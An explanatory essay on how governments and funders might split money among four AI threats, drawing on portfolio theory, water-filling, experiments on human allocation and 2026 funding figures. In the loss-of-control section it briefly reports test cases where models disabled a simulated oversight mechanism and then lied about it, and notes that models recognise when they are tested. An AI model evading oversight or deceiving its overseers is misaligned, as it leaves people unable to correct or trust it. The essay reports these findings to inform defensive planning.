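# Dividing a defense budget across AI threats when threats and defenses can fail together

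## The four threats and what diversification means

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help people break into computer networks, make biological weapons and manipulate what the public believes, and AI systems may one day operate outside anyone's control. Governments, foundations and companies spend money on protection against all four dangers. Their budgets are finite, so each must decide whether to spread its money over all four or concentrate it on one or two.

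Investors face a problem that looks similar, and since the 1950s they have had a theory that recommends diversification, which means holding many different assets rather than one. Only some of that reasoning applies to defense, and which parts apply affects where the money should go.

A threat here is one of the four dangers, and a defense is anything a budget can buy to make a threat less likely or less harmful. The division into four is partly a convention. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses nearly the same one. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code requires companies that provide AI models to always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists six risks,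 which include environmental and geopolitical ones but not manipulation, and says the categories in this literature seem "fairly subjective".

### The four threats

AI-enabled cyberattack is the use of AI to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code or carry out an intrusion. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that an AI developer made public in November 2025. An attacker had used the company's models to automate 80 to 90 percent of an intrusion, and people stepped in only at critical decision points. A typical defense uses AI tools to find vulnerabilities in a program so that its developers can patch them before an attacker can exploit them. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted in real software.

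In an AI-enabled biological attack, a person or group uses AI to help design, make or release a pathogen or toxin. The concern is largely that AI could supply expertise that used to be scarce. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. It is harder to establish how much this raises the chance of an attack, since an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. The typical defense is to restrict access to the materials. Companies that make DNA to order screen each request, so that a customer cannot simply buy the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen.

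Mass manipulation of information means using AI-generated text, images, voices or conversation to change what large numbers of people believe or do, without their full awareness. The laboratory evidence is strong. In one experiment with 76,977 participants, AI models shifted people's views on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. There was less evidence from outside the laboratory when Bengio and colleagues surveyed it at the end of 2025, and AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little sign that people shared the material widely. A typical defense is provenance marking, in which a camera or AI tool attaches a machine-readable signature to content so that others can check where it came from, though skilled actors can remove some of these marks.

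Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. So far, the evidence is limited to component behaviors seen in tests. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The typical defense is to test a model for dangerous abilities before release and monitor it afterwards. A known weakness of this defense is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

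The four threats have very different track records. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international body based in China, finds that misuse, damage to information and failures of critical systems already cause considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic loss of control remain poorly understood. A budget based on the number of past incidents would put almost everything into cyber and information defense. That might be right, but the incident count can't justify it, because an irreversible catastrophe would have no earlier cases to count.

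### Diversification in investment

The modern theory of diversification begins with Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952). Markowitz showed that an investor who cares only about expected return (the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities) should put everything into the security with the highest expected return, because any mixture averages that security with something worse. But he thought diversification was plainly sensible, so he concluded that the investor must also care about how far returns may stray from the average.

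The measure he used is variance, the average squared distance of a return from its expected value. A holding that returns either 30 percent or minus 10 percent, with equal chances, has an expected return of 10 percent. Each outcome lies 20 percentage points from that, so the variance is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which investors usually call volatility and which is 20 percent in this example.

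Correlation measures how closely two holdings move together. It is the expected value of the product of their deviations from their averages (the covariance), divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from minus 1, when the holdings always move proportionately in opposite directions, to plus 1, when they always move proportionately in the same direction. Two holdings of the kind just described have a correlation of 0.5 if their results match, both good or both bad, three times out of four, and zero if they match only half the time.

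Now let an investor divide money equally among n holdings, each with variance V, and let every pair have correlation r. Markowitz's general formula adds up the covariances of all pairs, each weighted by the two shares of the portfolio. Every holding also pairs with itself, which contributes V/n² each time, and n such terms come to V/n. There are n(n − 1) pairings of different holdings, and each contributes rV/n². The total is

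portfolio variance = V/n + (1 − 1/n)rV.

As n grows, V/n shrinks toward zero and the other part grows toward rV. When r is positive, diversification can remove the risk specific to each holding, but it cannot push the variance below rV. With a volatility of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.5, the minimum variance is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or a volatility of about 14 percent.

| Number of holdings | Portfolio volatility if r = 0 | Portfolio volatility if r = 0.5 |
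|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 14.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 14.1% |

Most of the available gain in the right-hand column comes from the first few holdings. Two uncorrelated holdings diversify as well as an unlimited number with a correlation of one half. Similarly, Markowitz observed that sixty railway securities are less diversified than sixty securities that also include utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time. *Markowitz Revisited* (Markowitz, 1976) calls the limit the "law of the average covariance".

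The number of defenses in a budget is a poor measure of how diversified it is. If a government funds ten cyber defenses that all depend on the same underlying software, a flaw in that software could make all ten fail together.

### Where the analogy breaks

Defense spending is meant to change the odds, while an investor's purchase normally does not affect them. Buying a few shares in a railway does not make the trains run better, and Markowitz notes that his argument about expected return requires that anticipated returns not depend on what the particular investor holds. In the model in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025), every dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead assumes diminishing returns,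 so the first million dollars lowers a risk by more than the tenth million. Under either assumption, a defender mainly needs to know how much each dollar reduces a threat, which the investor's formula does not include.

Unlike an investor, who can avoid the risk of railways by owning none, a defender who spends nothing on biological defense still faces the full biological threat. The defender is already exposed to all four threats, and the budget only determines which exposures shrink. Adding a fourth budget line does not dilute the other three dangers the way adding a fourth security dilutes an investor's stake in the other three.

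An investor can offset a loss in one holding with a gain in another, and can often wait out a bad year. Some losses from AI threats cannot be recovered in either way. Chin uses "catastrophic risk" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and "existential risk" for the subset that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Success against cyberattack would not compensate for an existential catastrophe. As Elga and colleagues put it, once one such catastrophe has happened, it matters much less which of the others also happen.

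This doesn't apply to everything the four threats include. Most cyberattacks and influence campaigns do damage that a society can repair, and for those an additive view, closer to the investor's, is reasonable because two incidents are roughly twice as bad as one. The World Internet Conference recommends fast response and containment for frequent harms, and testing, preset capability thresholds and shutdown options before deployment for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. A budget holder who wants to avoid catastrophe should therefore ask how much of each threat could end in something irreversible. That is probably a small part of the cyber threat and a much larger part of the loss-of-control threat.

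Attackers also look for undefended routes, whereas share prices in Markowitz's theory do not respond to how an investor divides a portfolio. AI companies can detect and block malicious users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline without a company monitoring them. Similarly, if DNA orders are screened, an attacker can try to obtain infectious material some other way.

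Such defenses are still useful. Synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen, so closing that route forces attackers onto harder ones, and some will give up. But a defense helps less after attackers adapt than on the day it starts, so an estimate that assumes attacks won't change will overstate its benefit. Tests for loss of control call for similar caution. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, spending more on the same kind of test may produce better scores but little extra safety.

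The largest difference is in the aim. Markowitz's investor accepts a somewhat lower average return in exchange for a less variable one. A defender who wants to get through a period with no catastrophe at all has almost no such trade to make. The outcome is either success or failure, so if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is s, the variance is s(1 − s), which depends only on s. At s = 0.90 the variance is 0.09, and at s = 0.95 it is 0.0475. When s is above one half, raising it always lowers the variance, so variance gives the defender no separate reason to spread money across threats. There are other good reasons to spread it, mainly that returns diminish and that the chances of surviving independent threats multiply, but these have to be worked out from the threats themselves.

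People seem inclined to spread the money anyway. Elga and colleagues asked 783 participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent existential risks. Participants were told the current chance of each disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that chance. They divided the money more evenly than was optimal. On an entropy measure of evenness, where an equal three-way split scores about 1.10, their allocations averaged 1.03 and the optimal allocations averaged 0.83. These were online volunteers working on invented problems, and a ministry with analysts may do better. Still, committees tend to settle on an equal split when nobody can agree, and the experiment gives some reason to distrust that choice.

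### Dependence among threats and dependence among defenses

In Markowitz's formula, positive correlation is always harmful because it raises the lowest variance that diversification can reach. In defense, dependence (any tendency of events to happen together or apart) has opposite effects depending on whether it is among the threats or among the defenses.

Suppose two threats each have a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If they always strike together, it is 90 percent, because both catastrophes fall in the same 10 percent of cases. Correlation has the opposite effect on layers, which are several defenses against the same threat that must all fail for the threat to succeed. Two layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks let through 1 percent if their failures are independent and 10 percent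 if they always fail together.

Dubey, Sahi and Wang (2024), in *Putting all eggs in one basket*, prove a general result that covers both cases. In one example, a manufacturer needs two inputs from a supplier and gets nothing from either alone. If each shipment arrives with probability p, sending the inputs separately succeeds with probability p², while sending them together succeeds with the higher probability p. In another example, an enemy wants to disable both of a country's communication networks. The enemy does best to load its weapons for the two networks onto the same missiles. Linking the strikes this way hurts the country, which can still communicate as long as one network survives. A defender is like the manufacturer when it must survive every threat, and like the country when it needs only one layer of defense to work.

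The favorable half of this result holds only if each threat's own probability stays the same. A common driver, one cause that makes several threats more likely at once, will usually violate this condition. General AI capability is the obvious candidate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how AI may at once increase what attackers can do, introduce new weaknesses into the systems they attack and shorten the time for a response. If such progress doubles the probability of each threat in the example to 20 percent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 percent even when they strike only together, slightly worse than the 81 percent for two independent threats at 10 percent.

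Threats that occur together can justify concentrating the budget, while defenses that fail together can justify spreading it. If a 5 percent threat occurs only when a 10 percent threat does too, eliminating the smaller one leaves the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, so the money is better spent on the larger threat or on whatever drives both. If layers of defense fail together, a second copy of the same protection adds little, but a different kind may add a lot. Both arguments can apply to one purchase. A single AI system that monitors for both intruders and misbehaving AI agents is an attractive defense against two threats with a common cause, but a flaw in it could leave both threats undetected.

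## Computing the best split when threats are independent

When threats are independent, the overall probability of survival is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. A budget holder who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe should choose the split that maximizes this product. That split depends on how much each additional dollar achieves. In the simplest case, the last dollar spent on a threat achieves as much as the first.

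### Linear returns

Elga and colleagues worked out the answer for this case. Set the budget to 1, and let vᵢ be the share that goes to threat i. Let sᵢ be the chance of surviving that threat with no spending, and let aᵢ be its addressability, which is how much the chance rises if the threat gets the whole budget. The task is to maximize

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ),

where the shares add up to 1 and none is negative. The model also assumes that even the whole budget could not remove any single risk completely.

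A product is awkward to maximize, but its logarithm is largest at the same split and turns the multiplication into addition. If cᵢ stands for the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ, each factor equals aᵢ(cᵢ + vᵢ), so

log S = a constant + log(c₁ + v₁) + log(c₂ + v₂) + … + log(cₙ + vₙ).

The slope of each logarithm is 1/(cᵢ + vᵢ), so the next dollar does the most good when spent on the threat with the smallest cᵢ + vᵢ. Elga and colleagues call the ratio cᵢ a threat's "complacency". It is high when survival is already likely, or when money can do little about the threat.

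The money should therefore go first to the threat with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that threat's level, cᵢ + vᵢ, until it reaches the ratio of the next threat in the ranking. From there the two threats receive equal amounts until their common level reaches the ratio of a third, and so on until the money runs out. A budget of 1 can raise a single threat's level by at most 1, so a second threat gets money only if its ratio is within 1 of the lowest. If k threats end up with funding and their average ratio is c̄, each of them receives

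vᵢ = 1/k + (c̄ − cᵢ).

Engineers call this water-filling, because the money behaves like water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor. *Water Filling in Communications* (Gowers, Hill and colleagues) applies it to dividing transmitter power among three communication channels, with floors at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. One unit of power fills all three to a level of 1.333, so the channels receive 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133.

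The threats in the following case lie further apart.

| Threat | Survival with no spending | Addressability | Ratio | Best share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 87.5% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 12.5% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0% |

The first 75 percent of the budget goes to threat A, which raises its level from 1.25 to 2. The remaining 25 percent is split equally between threats A and B. Threat C would receive funding only once the level reached 8, and this budget is far too small for that. The chances of survival become 0.85, 0.6375 and 0.8, and their product is 43.35 percent.

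With no spending, the product is 24 percent. An equal three-way split raises it to 36.9 percent, and spending everything on A raises it to 43.2 percent. Spending everything on A is therefore almost as good as the best split, while dividing the money equally falls more than six percentage points short. Most of that shortfall comes from taking money away from A, where it raises the product most.

B gets part of the budget even though each dollar spent on A adds the same amount to the chance of surviving A. As A becomes less likely to end everything, surviving B becomes worth more, and at some point the next dollar adds more to the chance of surviving both threats if it is spent on B.

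### When the risks are small

The rule also gives weight to how bad a threat already is. Elga and colleagues illustrate this with two catastrophes that people have a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 percent by five points, to 9 percent, is better than raising the 40 percent by forty points, to 80 percent, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent) rather than 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent).

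When Elga presented the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Vasco pointed out that its example problem, with disaster probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, implied an overall survival probability of less than 0.1 percent. Few people think the odds are that bad. If every risk is at most 10 percent, Vasco argued, the chance of surviving each one is close to 1, and multiplying by a number close to 1 changes little. The gain in overall survival is then roughly the sum of the reductions in the separate risks. If returns don't diminish, all the money should go wherever a dollar removes the most percentage points of risk.

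Elga largely agreed and replied with a calculation for two threats. Adding a small amount x to the chance of surviving one threat raises the chance of surviving both by x times the chance of surviving the other. If the chances are 90 and 99 percent, an improvement to the 90 percent chance is worth 10 percent more than an equal improvement to the 99 percent chance. If they are 80 and 99 percent, improving the lower one is worth about 24 percent more. Elga concluded that baseline survival makes some difference, but a modest one when every chance of survival is above 90 percent.

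That seems right for most published estimates of AI risk, though some go higher. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and their mean estimates exceeded 10 percent. Even so, a correction of 10 or 20 percent is small next to the uncertainty about what defenses accomplish, since someone may be unsure whether a program removes half a percentage point of risk or two points.

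When risks are small, dividing the budget is rarely best in the linear model. Suppose the chances of surviving two threats are 92 and 96 percent, and spending the whole budget on the first threat would raise its survival chance by half a percentage point. The first threat's ratio is then 0.92/0.005, or 184. The second threat should get money only if its ratio is below 185, which requires an addressability above 0.519 percentage points. If its addressability is above 0.525 points, its ratio is below 183 and it should get the whole budget. Dividing the money is best only between those two figures, a range of less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and nobody can estimate a defense program's effect that precisely.

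More generally, a second threat gets money only if its ratio exceeds the lowest ratio by a smaller proportion than a₁/s₁, where threat 1 has the lowest ratio. The quantity a₁/s₁ is the proportional increase in survival from spending the whole budget on threat 1. It was 80 percent in the case with threats A, B and C, so threats with quite different ratios could share the budget. If a foundation's budget changes the odds by only a fraction of a percent, the ratios must be almost equal for two threats to share it. With linear returns, the best choice for such a foundation is nearly always to fund one threat, so the main reason to spread money over independent threats has to be that returns diminish.

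### Diminishing returns and a $600 million example

Elga and colleagues acknowledge that linear returns are unrealistic in most settings. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a general reason to expect diminishing returns. A field such as cyber defense contains many different problems, and some cost thousands of times more to solve than others. Suppose there are about as many problems costing between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, and that the expensive ones are no more valuable on average. Solving the expensive group then adds roughly the same benefit as solving the cheap group, at ten times the price. On this reasoning, every doubling of resources adds roughly the same benefit, which makes returns logarithmic.

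The argument holds even if planners don't know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also modeled a field that works on 100 problems in parallel, with equal resources for each. After 1,000 units of spending, an additional unit achieved about a quarter as much as it had after 200 units. With exactly logarithmic returns, it would have achieved a fifth as much. The logarithmic pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and it doesn't hold if one solution is worth far more than all the others. It also fails for a defense with a threshold, where the first dollars achieve little or nothing.

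The arithmetic is easier with a slightly different curve, in which every $100 million spent on a threat halves its remaining risk. Spending $200 million therefore leaves a quarter of the original risk, and $300 million leaves an eighth. In this example, a government has $600 million to divide among four independent threats. With no spending, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent from loss of control, 4 percent from biological attack, 2 percent from cyberattack and 1 percent from manipulation of information. All of these figures are invented to be easy to follow and are not estimates of the real dangers.

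On this curve, the next million dollars removes about 0.7 percent of the risk that remains. The first million therefore removes 0.055 percentage points of risk for loss of control and 0.007 points for information. The size of a risk matters a great deal here because a larger risk gives each dollar more to remove, even though the forum discussion concluded that baseline survival hardly matters. In Elga and colleagues' terms, the larger risk has higher addressability.

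The money should always go to the largest remaining risk:

1. The first $100 million goes to loss of control and lowers that risk from 8 to 4 percent, level with biological attack.
2. The next $200 million goes equally to loss of control and biological defense, and lowers both risks to 2 percent, level with cyberattack.
3. The last $300 million goes equally to loss of control, biological and cyber defense, and lowers all three risks to 1 percent.

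The totals are $300 million for loss of control, $200 million for biological defense, $100 million for cyber defense and nothing for information. Each threat is left with a 1 percent risk. This split exactly maximizes the product of the survival probabilities, without assuming that the risks are small. If r is the remaining risk from a threat, the next dollar raises the logarithm of overall survival in proportion to r/(1 − r), which increases with r.

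*On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves* (2026) proves a similar result in insurance. An insurer divides a fixed reserve among several business units, and a larger reserve makes a unit less likely to run out of money. If the insurer weighs the probability of ruin the same way for every unit, the best split gives each unit that receives money the same probability of ruin.

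The following table compares the best split with some simpler ones. Amounts and risks are in the order loss of control, biological, cyber, information.

| Split | Amounts ($ million) | Remaining risks (%) | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 4 / 2 / 1 | 14.3% |
| All on loss of control | 600 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 4 / 2 / 1 | 7.0% |
| Equal | 150 / 150 / 150 / 150 | 2.8 / 1.4 / 0.7 / 0.4 | 5.2% |
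| In proportion to starting risk | 320 / 160 / 80 / 40 | 0.9 / 1.3 / 1.1 / 0.8 | 4.0% |
| Best | 300 / 200 / 100 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 3.9% |

Concentrating on the largest threat was nearly optimal for threats A, B and C, but it is now the worst way to spend the money. The last $300 million in that row only lowers the risk of losing control from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, while the biological risk stays at 4 percent.

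In this example, spending in proportion to the starting risks comes within about a tenth of a percentage point of the best result, even though it gives information defense $40 million and the best split gives it nothing. The proportional rule is useful because an official can apply it without knowing how fast returns diminish. It would be the best split if returns were logarithmic and the benefit of each doubling of spending were proportional to the starting risk.

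The zero for information is still likely to trouble a committee. Information accounts for about a quarter of the remaining risk, so the threat is not negligible. It gets nothing because $600 million is just enough to bring the other three threats down to its level. Any further money should be split equally among all four. With $1 billion, the best split would be $400 million, $300 million, $200 million and $100 million, and the total risk would be about 2 percent.

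The result depends heavily on the assumption that halving every threat costs the same. If each halving of the loss-of-control risk cost $200 million instead of $100 million, the best split would give that threat more money, about $350 million, but still leave its risk at about 2.4 percent. At $800 million per halving, its allocation would fall to about $240 million. A threat that is more expensive to reduce can therefore deserve either a larger or a smaller budget, depending on how much more expensive it is. The rule of equal remaining risks no longer applies in these cases, but the last dollar spent on each threat should still do the same amount of good.

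Some risk may also remain no matter how much is spent. In Jones's model, risk falls exponentially with spending, as it does here, but toward a floor, and in the baseline case spending can remove only half of the original risk. If spending could remove only half of the 8 percent loss-of-control risk, the best allocation to that threat would drop from $300 million to about $229 million, and information defense would receive about $24 million instead of nothing. Loss of control would still be by far the largest danger, at 4.8 percent, but it would deserve less money than before, so a planner who compared only the sizes of the threats would misallocate the budget.

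### How people divide such budgets

Elga and colleagues tested 2,072 people in the United States on the linear version of the problem. In their first experiment, each participant played the director of an organization that works to reduce existential risk and solved six problems from a set of 120. The researchers chose the risks and their addressability so that the optimal answers covered the range from an even split to spending the entire budget on one risk.

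One error was the preference, already described, for even splits. The entropy comparison behind that finding appears to use the average split for each problem. If so, part of the gap may come from disagreement, because the splits of people who concentrate on different risks also look even when averaged.

The other error was that participants responded too weakly to baseline survival. The researchers fitted a formula in which spending on a risk rises with its addressability and falls with its baseline survival, each with its own weight. The weights were 2.98 on addressability and 3.63 on baseline survival for the optimal splits, compared with 2.39 and 0.97 for the participants' splits. People noticed where money would work, but gave much less attention to how likely they already were to survive the risk. They were not simply adding the survival chances instead of multiplying them, because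 someone who did that would have put everything on the most addressable risk.

A second experiment presented the same problems in two other ways. One group of 797 saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply that chance, which contains the same information as the ratio in the optimal rule. Neither presentation helped. The correlation between people's splits and the optimal ones was 0.52 in both groups, compared with 0.74 in the first experiment, and the weight on baseline survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59 percent of those who saw it failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

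Elga and colleagues also report t-tests that showed no difference in mean allocations between the presentations. Those tests could not have detected a difference, because three shares of a budget always add up to 100 percent, so the mean share is one third however people divide it. The correlations and the fitted weights are better evidence.

Of the two errors, ignoring baseline survival does little harm if every AI risk is below 10 percent, for the reason Vasco gave. Splitting the budget too evenly does more harm, although diminishing returns reduce it. In the $600 million example, an equal split leaves 1.3 percentage points more risk than the best one.

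*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* studied repeated choices that are closer to that example, because spending halved the risk in the same way. Participants played 100 rounds in which the chance of "extinction" was 2.5, 5 or 10 percent. Extinction wiped out their accumulated bonus and ended any further earnings. Before each draw, they could spend some of their earnings, and every £0.02 halved the risk for that round.

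The first halving of a 10 percent risk removes 5 percentage points, so it is worth paying £0.02 for if a player stands to lose more than £0.40, counting future earnings. The first halving of a 2.5 percent risk removes only 1.25 points, so the player must stand to lose more than £1.60. Players should therefore have spent much more in the dangerous rounds, but they spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones. They also failed to adjust properly as the game went on, and went extinct more often than they would have under the optimal strategy. *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* reports that people's choices in a related task were qualitatively in line with the optimum, so people may understand what extinction means for their decisions and still misjudge how much to spend.

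Other experiments have found a bias in the opposite direction. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nine experiments with 3,653 people. Success depended on meeting two independent requirements, and participants could improve the chance of meeting one. If the chances are 20 and 40 percent, for instance, raising the first to 35 percent or the second to 70 percent lifts the overall chance from 8 to 14 percent. In one experiment, 59 percent of participants were willing to work for an improvement to the less likely requirement, compared with 49 percent for an equally valuable improvement to the more likely one. In another, 87 percent of 67 managers chose to strengthen the weaker part of an imaginary engineering project when both options were equally good.

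So people gave too little weight to a low chance of survival when they divided a budget among three risks, and too much when they decided whether to fix the weaker of two requirements, which may be because the tasks differed. Lewis and colleagues also found that less attentive participants tended toward the opposite error, apparently because they compared the raw sizes of the improvements. It would be unwise to assume that a real committee will err in a particular direction.

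Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers several complete budgets, each labeled with the total risk it would leave, instead of asking them to compare individual projects. They did not test this, but Lewis and colleagues have some relevant evidence. Their participants still preferred the weaker requirement when told how an improvement would change the overall chance of success, but not when they chose between two complete lotteries with the same odds as the improved options. A ministry could show its committee whole splits, as in the table above, with the total risk beside each.

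## Counting what others already spend

In the $600 million example, one government made every decision. In practice, many governments, foundations and companies pay for defense against the same threats, and the remaining risk depends on their combined spending. When returns diminish, a funder should therefore try to balance the field's total spending rather than its own. A foundation that gives all its money to one neglected threat may still be making the field's spending more diversified.

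### A small funder joins a large one

This example uses the same invented risks of 8, 4, 2 and 1 percent, and every $100 million spent on a threat halves its risk. A large funder has already spent $300 million on loss of control and $200 million on biological defense, which brings both risks down to 1 percent. Nobody has spent anything on the other two threats, so cyber remains at 2 percent and information at 1 percent. A second funder now has $100 million to spend. Combined amounts are listed in the order loss of control, biological, cyber, information.

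| Where the new $100 million goes | Combined spending ($ million) | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Not spent | 300 / 200 / 0 / 0 | 4.9% |
| Loss of control | 400 / 200 / 0 / 0 | 4.4% |
| Information | 300 / 200 / 0 / 100 | 4.4% |
| Equal split | 325 / 225 / 25 / 25 | 4.1% |
| Cyber | 300 / 200 / 100 / 0 | 3.9% |

The newcomer does best by giving everything to cyber defense, because that completes the best split of $600 million. It would choose loss of control, which has the highest starting risk, if it ignored the large funder, and it would split the money equally if it wanted a diversified portfolio of its own.

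A lack of other funders is not enough to show which threat to fund. Information was as neglected as cyber, but spending on information achieves no more than extra spending on loss of control, because both risks were already at 1 percent.

Concentrating isn't always right for the newcomer either. If the large funder had divided its $500 million in the best way, it would have spent about $267 million on loss of control, $167 million on biological defense and $67 million on cyber. The newcomer should then divide its $100 million equally among those three threats.

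A funder needs to know what others plan to spend as well as what they have spent. If the newcomer gives everything to loss of control and the large funder can still move $100 million from there to cyber defense, the combined split is again the best one. The newcomer's money still helps, but its choice of threat has made no difference. If two newcomers notice the gap in cyber defense at the same time and each puts $100 million into it, the total risk is 3.5 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for the best use of the same $700 million.

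### Budgets in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and has published one of the few breakdowns of spending by area. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. In both 2024 and 2025, AI safety received between five and six times as much as biosecurity.

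The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is newer to this work. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four programs: life sciences, jobs and the economy, community projects, and what the foundation calls AI resilience. That money counted toward an earlier $25 billion commitment to AI resilience and curing diseases.

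The OpenAI Foundation's resilience program began with biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on children and young people. By about June it had added cyber defense, and Zaremba, who heads the program, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. He gave one total for all four areas. On October 1 the foundation's home page still linked to that post as the latest news on AI resilience.

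OpenAI itself has separately promised $1 billion for cyber defense (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026), mostly in subsidized access to its cybersecurity models, with training and technical help. The intended users include water systems, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI wants them to use the full amount within six months, starting in the United States.

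The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists most of the other philanthropic money. By its figures, which are often best guesses, Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three quarters of the listed total for 2025 and more than half of the roughly $1.8 billion expected for 2026. If it moved a tenth of its 2026 AI budget from one threat to another, the shift would equal all the giving planned for that year by Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit and one of the larger funders listed. Smaller funders therefore have good reason to ask Coefficient Giving about its plans before they settle their own.

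| Funder and program | Amount and date | Threats | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Loss of control and general AI safety | Commitments, some for several years |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $65 million in 2025; over $150 million so far in 2026 | Biological | Commitments, not all specific to AI |
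| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience (Zaremba) | Over $130 million, about June 2026 | Biological, cyber, loss of control; also young people | Grants not yet final |
| OpenAI Foundation, wider commitment (Taylor) | $25 billion, restated March 2026, no end date | As above, plus disease research | Pledge |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion, September 2026, over six months | Cyber | Mostly subsidized access |
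| Longview Philanthropy (*AI safety funder bulletin*) | $60 million in 2025; about $350 million in 2026 | AI safety, not split by threat | Money directed, including donors' own |
| Macroscopic Ventures (*AI safety funder bulletin*) | $30 million in 2025; $100 million in 2026 | Misuse, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare | Planned giving for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (*AI safety funder bulletin*) | $35 million in 2025; $20–40 million in 2026 | Mostly existential risk from AI | Planned giving for 2026 |
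| Schmidt Sciences (*AI safety funder bulletin*) | $10 million in 2025; $20 million in 2026 | AI safety research | Estimate for 2026 |

Government spending is harder to assign to specific AI threats. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, studies both misuse and loss of control, so a planner would have to divide its budget among several threats. US federal spending on cyber defense and biodefense protects against all intrusions and outbreaks, whether or not AI plays a part. If a government spent a hypothetical $10 billion a year on cyber defense, counting 2 percent of it as defense against AI-enabled attacks would add $200 million to the field's total. Counting half would add $5 billion, more than all the 2026 figures in the table combined, excluding the $25 billion pledge.

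There is little reason to use either percentage, because a patched server resists AI-assisted intruders as well as it resists others. It is probably better to estimate each threat's starting risk with existing public programs already running, and to count only new money as spending.

### Why the sums are hard to compare

Three of the largest figures for 2026 are each about $1 billion, but they measure different things. Coefficient Giving's figure is a year of grant commitments for AI safety, the OpenAI Foundation's covers causes ranging from Alzheimer's research to job losses, and OpenAI's consists mostly of access to its own products.

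Pledges can also far exceed the money paid out. OpenAI's nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to OpenAI's tax form for that year. In 2025 it made about $41 million in grants, against assets of $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Those assets are shares and rights to shares in OpenAI, not cash. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, says that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million.

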